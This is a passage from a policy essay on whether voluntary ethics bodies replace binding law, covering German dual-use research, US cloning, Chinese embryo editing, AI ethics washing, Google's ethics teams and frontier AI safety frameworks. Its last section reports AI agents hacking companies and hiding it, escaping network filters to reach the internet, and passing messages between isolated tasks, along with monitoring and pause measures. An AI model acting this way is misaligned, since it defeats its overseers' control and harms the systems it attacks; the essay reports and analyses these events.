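4. a government report to parliament every four years on whether the system worked and whether it should become an approval procedure.

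The proposal was fairly mild. Researchers would have had to consult the commission, but only some members of the Council wanted a federal agency that could refuse approval. A negative opinion would have depended mainly on funders for its force, and the Council urged them not to pay for the project in that case.

Silja Vöneky explained in *Ethikrat*, an interview from August 2014, why the Council had not proposed a ban. She said a ban has to be precise, which means it could be out of date within months. In her view, a voluntary code was not enough either, because the German constitution protects the freedom of research and so parliament, not the researchers, had to decide where that freedom ends. The Council expected about ten cases a year, few enough for one expert commission to examine carefully.

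In June 2014, a month after the Council's opinion, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy, published the scientists' rival plan in a code of their own. They wanted research institutions to set up local ethics committees, supported by a joint national committee.

In October 2015 the Greens, then in opposition, moved that the government draft the law the Council had asked for. A parliamentary committee rejected the motion in January 2016. The Bundestag's *Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken* (2016) gives the reasons. The Christian Democrats said the recommendations of the DFG and the Leopoldina were already sufficient. The Social Democrats thought self-regulation might be enough and wanted to watch it for a year. The government said the scientists' committees would do the job of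 the commission the Council had proposed.

This is more direct evidence of substitution than any of the American episodes offers, because legislators rejected a binding rule and, in the same meeting, cited a voluntary system as one of their reasons. But the motion was far from becoming law, since it only asked for a bill, and governing parties in Germany seldom vote for opposition motions. The Christian Democrats also feared for the freedom of research and doubted that a law could define every misuse. The Social Democrats objected that the proposal covered only the life sciences and that cutting public funds would not stop privately funded work. The voluntary system probably made the motion easier to reject, but it did not win over anyone known to have supported a law.

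Since then, the local committees have had little to do. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, counted at least 122 of them. Between 2016 and 2023 the committees considered at least 124 cases, about one each, and gave outright negative opinions on nine. The cases come from every field of research, so the figures don't show how many involved pathogens. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also report that at many institutions the work is still not an established, continuous process. Vöneky had warned in 2014 that a committee at every university would be a poor use of resources and would produce inconsistent decisions.

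The government had promised to consider at the turn of 2017 to 2018 whether it needed to legislate, but the law that the Council, the country's official ethics body, had argued for was not passed. The joint committee's mandate now runs until 2030, according to the Leopoldina. Scientific organisations created the local committees. One could still say that ethics committees took the place of a law, since they call themselves committees for *ethics* in security-relevant research.

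Germany had passed an earlier law, on genetic engineering, once industry needed it. Between 1984 and 1987 the politician Wolf-Michael Catenhusen chaired a parliamentary inquiry that recommended binding safety rules for the technology. Parliament was slow to act until November 1989, when a court in Hesse ruled that the chemical company Hoechst could not run a plant using genetically modified bacteria unless a statute permitted the technology. Industry then needed a law, and Germany had a Genetic Engineering Act by the following summer. In 2015 Catenhusen, by then deputy chairman of the Ethics Council, urged parliament to create the dual-use commission, but no company needed that statute.

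### Why the United States has no federal ban on cloning children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. They had put the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on cloning humans. Knowles (2000), in *Science Policy and the Law*, points out that Clinton announced a ban on federal funding for such work in early March, long before the report was ready, and that members of Congress had already proposed several bills.

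In June, the commission reported that trying to clone a child would be unsafe and asked Congress to prohibit it in both private and public clinics. It wanted the ban to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and to be worded so that it did not restrict other research. Clinton sent Congress a bill proposing a similar ban.

Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning children, but members disagreed about what else to ban. Scientists also hoped to use the technique to grow replacement tissue that a patient's body would not reject, and Knowles explains that both uses begin with creating an embryo. Opponents of abortion could not accept a law that let scientists create cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them, while patient groups and the biotechnology industry opposed any law that stopped the research.

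Each side was strong enough to block the other. In February 1998 a bill against both uses got 42 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate, with 54 against. The House passed a similar ban in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither. In 2007 the House rejected a bill that would have banned only cloning to produce children. In 2002 a second presidential council on bioethics had unanimously endorsed such a ban, but its members split ten to seven over a moratorium on cloning for research.

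A majority of the House voted twice for a federal ban on human cloning, even after milder measures had left less for a ban to add. Besides the ban on funding, a federation of biology societies had adopted a voluntary five-year moratorium in September 1997. The Food and Drug Administration had asserted that existing law already let it regulate human cloning, and by 2000 several states, including California and Michigan, had laws of their own. These measures may have weakened the demand for a federal statute, but they did not end it. The dispute about embryos is enough to explain why the ban failed, much as the dispute about local rules had helped to defeat the recombinant DNA bill in 1978.

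Knowles, a lawyer at the Hastings Center, wanted the United States to build a broad framework on the British model instead of passing narrow laws in reaction to each discovery. Thirty years earlier, her own institute had rejected advice to get laws passed. Her praise for Britain was a little generous, because the 1990 Act had a gap. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation and banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but Dolly's creators had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made this way.

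Parliament then took less than three weeks to make it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. It could act quickly because Britain had already decided, in 1990 and again in early 2001, that scientists could do research on embryos under licence, so legislators could vote only on the cloning of children. The speed had little to do with better ethical advice, since the American commission had recommended the same prohibition four years earlier.

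### China after the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they had no criminal penalty of their own. He Jiankui had produced a certificate of ethical approval from a private hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital said the signatures appeared to be forged, and government investigators concluded in January 2019 that he had faked the review.

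An honest committee could have refused permission, but a forged certificate got the project past people who did not check it. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, an offence aimed mainly at unqualified doctors. Prosecutors had to rely on a general law, as they had in the unsuccessful Birmingham prosecution.

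More specific laws followed quickly. The Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to comply with the law, and forbids it to endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect that March made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. Offenders face up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and three to seven years if they are especially serious. The offence does not cover editing an embryo that stays in the laboratory. Courts have to decide what counts as "serious", and He Jiankui's conviction is no guide because it came before the amendment.

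A third law, the Biosecurity Law, deals with dangers to the wider public. In force since April 2021, it sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Institutions must get approval for the riskier work or register it, and individuals may not do it on their own. The rules apply regardless of who funds the work, so on paper they go further than any US rules on dangerous experiments. The He Jiankui case was one reason for the law, but COVID-19 probably did more to speed it up.

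It is hard to call China's earlier rules a substitute for a criminal ban. China had no such ban at the time, but there is little sign that anyone had proposed one and dropped it because the rules existed. The country's bioethicists did not defend the old system either, and several, including Qiu Renzong, a founder of the field in China, publicly called for tighter regulation in 2019.

### What turned advice into law

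| Case | What advisers wanted | What happened | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| British genetic manipulation, 1976–1978 | Expert review of experiments | Compulsory notification in 1978 | A general safety statute |
| British embryo research, 1984–1990 | Licensing authority, 14-day limit | Both enacted in 1990 | A threatened ban, and a bill that settled the main dispute |
| US cloning, 1997–2007 | Temporary ban on cloning children | No federal ban | Deadlock over embryo research |
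| Chinese embryo editing, 2018–2021 | Tighter regulation | Criminal and civil provisions | A scandal and a determined government |
| German dual-use research, 2014–2016 | Duty to consult a national commission | Voluntary local committees | Opposition from science organisations, and no support from the governing parties |

Five cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. They are also a biased sample, since most are known because an ethics body asked for a law or failed in public. A commission that quietly persuaded a minister to do nothing would be much harder to find. Still, the cases make some simple explanations unlikely.

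Neither an official mandate nor public alarm was enough to produce a law. Governments had commissioned the Warnock inquiry, the American commission and the German opinion, but only Warnock's proposals became law. Dolly caused as much alarm in Washington as He's experiment did in Beijing, yet only China responded with legislation. Legislators could pass a law without agreeing about ethics. British MPs were deeply divided over embryos, but their bill let them settle the question by a vote, while American supporters of rival bans preferred no law to the other side's version.

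Existing statutes helped in Britain and gave Chinese prosecutors a basis for charges, but they can also weaken the case for a new law. The German government listed its laboratory safety laws when it argued against the Council's proposal, and Congress had one less reason to act quickly because the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cloning.

The explanation that best fits the democratic cases is whether the people whom the law would bind wanted it. British embryologists and German chemical companies came to want a statute because they might otherwise have had to stop work. German virologists in 2016, like American molecular biologists in 1977, could keep a voluntary system they had largely designed. A regulator's support alone seems to matter less, since the Food and Drug Administration was willing to police cloning and the United States still did not ban it. China is the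 exception, because its government could legislate without first persuading the scientists.

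## The charge of ethics washing and how to test it

Technology companies took up ethics so quickly that many people became suspicious. A 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, summarised by the website AI Myths, found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. In 2018 critics began to call the companies' adoption of ethics "ethics washing", after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. The charge resembles the suspicion about bioethics, except that in AI the companies that a law would bind often wrote the principles and hired the ethicists themselves.

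### Where the charge came from

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner blames policymakers as much as companies, arguing that officials agreed "something must be done" about technology but not on what, and settled on ethics as the easy option. The European Commission, for example, planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission didn't simply call for its implementation. Guidelines would turn rights that people can claim in court into recommendations.

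Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made the accusation as a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote those guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term, and it does not appear in the guidelines published in April 2019. Companies employed 23 of the group's members and trade associations employed three, while only four members were experts in ethics.

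Metzinger (2019) had complained in March, in slides for an event at the European Parliament, that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". The next month, he wrote in a newspaper article that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation (quoted in Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). He also told Times Higher Education that companies were funding university research for the same purpose (*Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, 2019).

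Metzinger's account is more balanced than the slogan. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", though he was not proud of them. Academics as well as industry were responsible for cuts. Metzinger had wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, but two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed in.

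Rodrigo Ochigame made the broadest version of the charge after working for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), he argued that industry could accept voluntary principles or a moderate law requiring technical adjustments, but not a law that restricted or banned a product. Talk of "ethical AI" suited companies because it presented most problems as fixable by such adjustments. For instance, if the problem with police facial recognition is bias, the remedy is better software, which companies can sell, but if the problem is police surveillance itself, better software may make it worse.

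### What the critics have shown

People who accuse a company of ethics washing may mean that its ethics work is empty, that the company does it to avoid regulation, or that it has prevented or delayed a law. Only the third would count as substitution. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) reviews scholars' definitions of the term, some of which concern behaviour and others intentions. Eight of the works it cites mention the aim of forestalling regulation, but none of the elements of ethics washing it lists requires the attempt to succeed.

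One of the three claims can be true while another is false. In the model of forestalling, strong voluntary rules prevent a law more reliably than weak ones do, so a company could do excellent ethics work in order to avoid a law. An empty ethics council might also fail to mislead anyone.

There is good evidence that principles alone change little. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a study in which a large computing association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation actively enforced it and made it part of its culture. Some sets of principles still have substance. Klöver and Fanta criticised the European guidelines but found them unusually concrete, for instance in telling developers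 to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it.

The evidence about motive comes mostly from insiders. Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, belonged to the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded in 2016. When the lab's researchers objected to algorithms that help judges decide whom to jail before trial, Ito complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". But he also said that one of the Partnership's founders had meant it to be more substantive. Ochigame concedes that none of the major companies in the group sold such algorithms, so they had little to lose from a strict law on them.

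Ochigame also interviewed Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of research on fair algorithms. She said that managers at Microsoft had encouraged her work because the company wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". A company might say this whether it wanted to obey a law or avoid one. Microsoft's preference for mild rules is much clearer, because it lobbied openly for them.

The critics have offered the least evidence that ethics washing succeeds in preventing regulation. Mittelstadt says that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate, but he doesn't identify a policymaker who acted on that reason. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, although the industry had already published many ethical principles. Washington State is a better example for the critics. In March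 2020 it passed the milder kind of law that Microsoft favoured, rather than the moratorium that civil liberties groups wanted. But Microsoft got that result by lobbying for a weaker law, and its ethical principles may have added little to that effort.

The critics can document a short delay in Brussels. The expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but according to Klöver and Fanta it interrupted that discussion in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and had not resumed it five months later. The deleted red lines later entered the law through the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, though it exempts military systems. Klöver and Fanta had also suggested that a German data ethics commission might be part of what Metzinger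 called ethics as a substitute for regulation. In October 2019 that commission recommended binding European rules and a ban on the most harmful systems.

### Bietti's reply

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies misuse ethics, but says many critics have begun to confuse moral philosophy with the boards and codes that companies create in its name. She thinks this "ethics bashing" misunderstands philosophy in three ways, treating it as a public relations strategy, as an alternative to political organising, or as an academic exercise of no practical use. For Bietti, ethics is a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including the policy of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

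Some writers do fit her description. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) likens AI ethicists to bioethicists, whom it accuses of legitimising industry's plans, and calls it "ridiculous" to assume that the companies' owners have a legitimate interest in ethics. That may be true of some employers, but it has no bearing on whether an ethicist's argument is sound. A critic who wants to ban accurate facial recognition also needs a moral argument, because the software would work as its makers promised. Metzinger's red lines were themselves moral philosophy, and Mary Warnock's inquiry led to a statute.

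Bietti's reply is less effective against Wagner, who wanted ethics and law to work together and acknowledged that many ethicists do rigorous work. He proposed six minimum standards for such work:

1. regular participation by the people affected;
2. independent outside oversight;
3. openness about how decisions are made;
4. a stable and justified list of values;
5. no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights;
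6. a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law.

Distinguishing ethics from its corporate use also leaves the problem of money unsolved. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, describes a case, loosely based on published research, in which a doctoral student joins a project with a large technology company to advise on responsible AI. His colleagues challenge his recommendations and set them aside, or ignore them. His reasoning may be excellent, as Bietti would insist, but the project can still advertise that it has an ethicist. Herzog and colleagues distinguish this from a funder's influence over which questions a whole field studies, which is closer to Carl Elliott's complaint about corporate money in bioethics. A sponsor can have that influence without misrepresenting anyone's work.

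### Principles borrowed from medicine

AI ethics took much of its vocabulary from bioethics. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of principles for AI, including one drawn up in 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. It sorted the 47 principles in these sets under the four principles of bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. The European expert group then adopted a similar list of four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

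This borrowing was not simply a way to avoid law, because Floridi and colleagues also recommended a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency. One of the people who made this recommendation worked for DigitalEurope, the technology industry's main lobby in Brussels.

Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the principles worked in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies that owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people a system affects may not be the company's customers. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the bank and the applicant may want different things from it.

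Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as Tuskegee led to more specific standards. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. Hospitals and medical societies have used ethics committees and decisions on earlier cases to turn broad principles into working rules. In AI, two companies can both promise fairness but mean incompatible things by it, and there is no established procedure for deciding between them.

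Finally, negligent doctors can be sued or lose their licences, but software engineers generally don't need a licence, and their professional associations can do little more than expel them. Mittelstadt therefore proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, though he doubts that strong accountability will come soon.

His argument is persuasive for clinical medicine, but he is a little too generous to medical research. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with a shared aim, but that did not protect their subjects. Enforceable rules on consent came later. AI development may also be less like a doctor's visit than like research on dangerous pathogens, where most of the people at risk are strangers to the researchers.

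### A test of organisational power

Of the three claims, emptiness is the easiest for an outsider to check. Biddle and colleagues define an ethics office as a unit that works with the rest of an organisation, including its researchers and engineers, to bring its AI into line with ethical values. They argue that such an office is more than symbolic if, and only if, it has power, meaning that it can get others to do what they would not otherwise do. To say when a unit has power, they use a theory that organisation researchers published in 1971. The unit must meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

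1. It copes with uncertainty on the organisation's behalf, for example by influencing which products to release when nobody knows how they will affect the public.
2. Nobody else could easily do its job.
3. It is central, which means that its work connects with that of other units and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main work.

Biddle and colleagues turn this into questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could ask. Some test whether the office is genuine. Are its values specific to the organisation's work? Does it issue requirements to engineers, or only general advice? Can staff report problems to it in confidence? Others test whether it has power. Do certain projects need its approval, both before they start and while they run? Has it ever refused? Do other units obey its decisions? What would go wrong without it?

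The last questions concern the office's resources and independence: its budget, the number and qualifications of its staff, who can dismiss them, and whether employees may criticise the company publicly. These matter because a powerful office can still be part of ethics washing if it is too small for the company, if the company bypasses it when a deadline is close, or if managers use it to cover up misconduct.

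Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office takes on an obligation to answer such questions, so a refusal is some evidence that the office is symbolic. This seems fair as long as a refusal isn't treated as proof, since the company may have legal reasons for silence. Good answers don't prove that the office is effective either, because a skilled communications department can write them for a weak office.

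The requirement of centrality is an awkward fit for an office meant to block risky products, because closing an office that regularly delays them would speed up a company's main work, at least for a while. The office becomes indispensable only if someone would punish the company for closing it. Biddle and colleagues recognise this and name three possible sources of power: pressure from customers and the public, pressure from government, and demands from investors, managers or staff who are hard to replace. An IRB meets the requirement because a university that closed it would have to stop its federally funded research on people. An ethics office without such backing depends on the goodwill of the managers it is supposed to restrain.

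### Two cases at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council to help it apply its AI principles to difficult subjects such as facial recognition. The eight members were unpaid and would have met four times a year, and Google's engineers could have ignored their advice. One member soon withdrew. According to the Press Herald, more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

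Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, told the Press Herald that she didn't believe the council was just for show. She said Google had to worry about liability and needed to demonstrate that it had tried to build its products properly. She may have been right about Google's motive, but the council would still have failed the test of power. Google's employees had more power than the council. Their protest ended it, and earlier protests had led Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video.

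Google's Ethical AI team, a group of full-time researchers led by the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, is a harder case. In late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and in December the company ended her employment. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files out of the company.

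| Question | Advisory council, 2019 | Ethical AI team, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it work with engineers? | No | Yes, through research and advice |
| Could it stop a product? | No | No formal veto |
| Was it hard to replace? | It did no work that anyone had to replace | Its expertise was scarce, but Google soon put a new manager in charge |
| Did its loss disrupt the company? | No | It caused protests and a senior resignation, but language model work continued |
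| Could members criticise the company? | Yes, as outsiders | Managers could block their papers |

The team did substantive work. Its members had helped develop "model cards", short documents describing what an AI model is for and where it performs badly, and companies across the industry adopted them. The disputed paper also contained criticism that a team kept only for show would not have written. But the team could not make its managers publish that criticism, let alone slow down a product. In May 2021, three months after Mitchell's dismissal, Google presented LaMDA, a new language model for conversation.

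By the test of Biddle and colleagues, the team had a little power over methods and documentation, and almost none over the company's main plans. Judging one team does not settle whether the whole company was ethics washing. Google had a separate process for checking projects against its principles, and in December 2018 it had said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition. Neither case offers evidence about whether Google's ethics work delayed a law.

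### Cuts since 2021

Several other companies have since closed teams of this kind. Twitter dismissed its ethical AI team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and dissolved its outside Trust and Safety Council the next month. Microsoft cut a team that helped product designers apply its principles in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. Biddle and colleagues observe that companies have apparently closed such offices without much disruption, which suggests that they were never central. Twitter is a weaker example because its new owner dismissed about half the staff at once, which made it hard to attribute disruption to the loss of any one team.

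Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules. A central office that sets rules may be less likely to be cut than a team of advisers because it can also help a company comply with laws such as the AI Act, although one company's choice is weak evidence for this. The safety teams at the leading AI laboratories have a partly separate history, since their work includes testing whether a new model is safe enough to release.

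## AI companies' safety teams and the arrival of binding AI law

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ teams to test each new model and advise on whether it is safe to release. Most of these companies have also published a safety framework, which explains what the tests are for and what the company promises to do about a bad result. The frameworks were purely voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since passed binding laws on the same models. The companies have lobbied on these laws while rewriting their own rules. Researchers can follow both the lobbying and the rewriting as they happen, rather than waiting for archives to open, to see whether the companies' rules are taking the place of binding law.

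### How a safety framework works

In 2023 the UK government described the basic method in guidance for AI companies. A developer decides in advance how much risk is too much, commits to particular safeguards at each risk threshold, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. The guidance built on promises that leading companies had made at the White House that July. The companies said they intended those promises to last until regulations covered the same issues.

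*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks that followed. They typically include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and some internal and external oversight. They also commit companies to testing the full extent of a model's abilities, because a team that doesn't try hard to draw out a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

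OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that its new model Astra might be Critical for hacking, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating did not stop OpenAI from selling Astra, but it obliged the company to add stronger safeguards first.

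Under the same framework, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, so managers who want to release a model can overrule the people who advise against it. A committee of the board oversees the decision. An IRB has more power over its university than the advisory group has over OpenAI. Under the Common Rule, university officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused.

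### Pauses and restricted releases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into several companies and tried to hide what they had done. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

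OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. When the system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, a substantial expense that no law required.

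The investigators rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning is an unreliable guide to a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to discourage models from hiding their intentions.

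A second failure followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It admitted that in its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

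Training resumed on 1 October. Later that month, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reported setting its own models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to break out of isolated machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls that include training without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and a separate system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

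These measures are good evidence that safety work can constrain a company. OpenAI lost time and money to them, and they interrupted its main business, which Google's ethics teams never managed to do. But both pauses followed an incident, and both ended when OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough. The September pause also came amid pressure from lawmakers. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI may have acted partly to head off legislation, though the pause would still have been a real constraint.

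Anthropic showed restraint without waiting for a public disaster. In April 2026 it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed general access to this level of ability by about two months and gave defenders a head start.

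Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Six months earlier it had rewritten its framework, dropping a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its leaders reasoned that stopping alone would not help if less careful rivals carried on. They may be right, but a company can withdraw such a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, which is when the public most needs it.

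### Departures and dismissals

OpenAI has closed at least three teams with a role in safety since 2024. In 2023 it had promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. In October 2024 OpenAI closed a team that advised on readiness for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it closed another that promoted the company's mission. It moved many of the staff to other teams, so we cannot tell from the closures how much safety work it gave up.

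The departures of autumn 2026 attracted more attention. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself (AFP, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026).

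David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he objected more to the company's culture than to any missing rule. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

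Robinson's objection applies even to a well-run safety team. Trial and error suited recombinant DNA because the early experiments turned out to be harmless, but it is much less suitable for a technology where a single error could do great harm.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees at about the same time. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he did so.

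OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said that all three fired employees had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The former employees also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would place assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company. The dismissals may still have taught employees to be careful about what they tell these assessors.

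On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In September he had told the UN Security Council that the companies concede the risk of catastrophe but say they are locked in a race.

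If everyone who worries about safety follows his advice and leaves, the companies lose the staff who raise alarms, and outside evaluators lose the insiders who understand what they need to see. But a respected safety team also makes a company look responsible and may help it recruit. Whether to stay depends largely on whether the team can stop anything. In 2026 OpenAI's safety staff gained some power to stop a training run, but nobody outside top management gained the power to stop a release.

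### What an outside reviewer found

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and lets METR review parts of them. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the danger that AI might automate AI research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers.

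In its next report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November 2026 METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help. The two figures measure different things, but METR concluded in its review of the August report, also from November, that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

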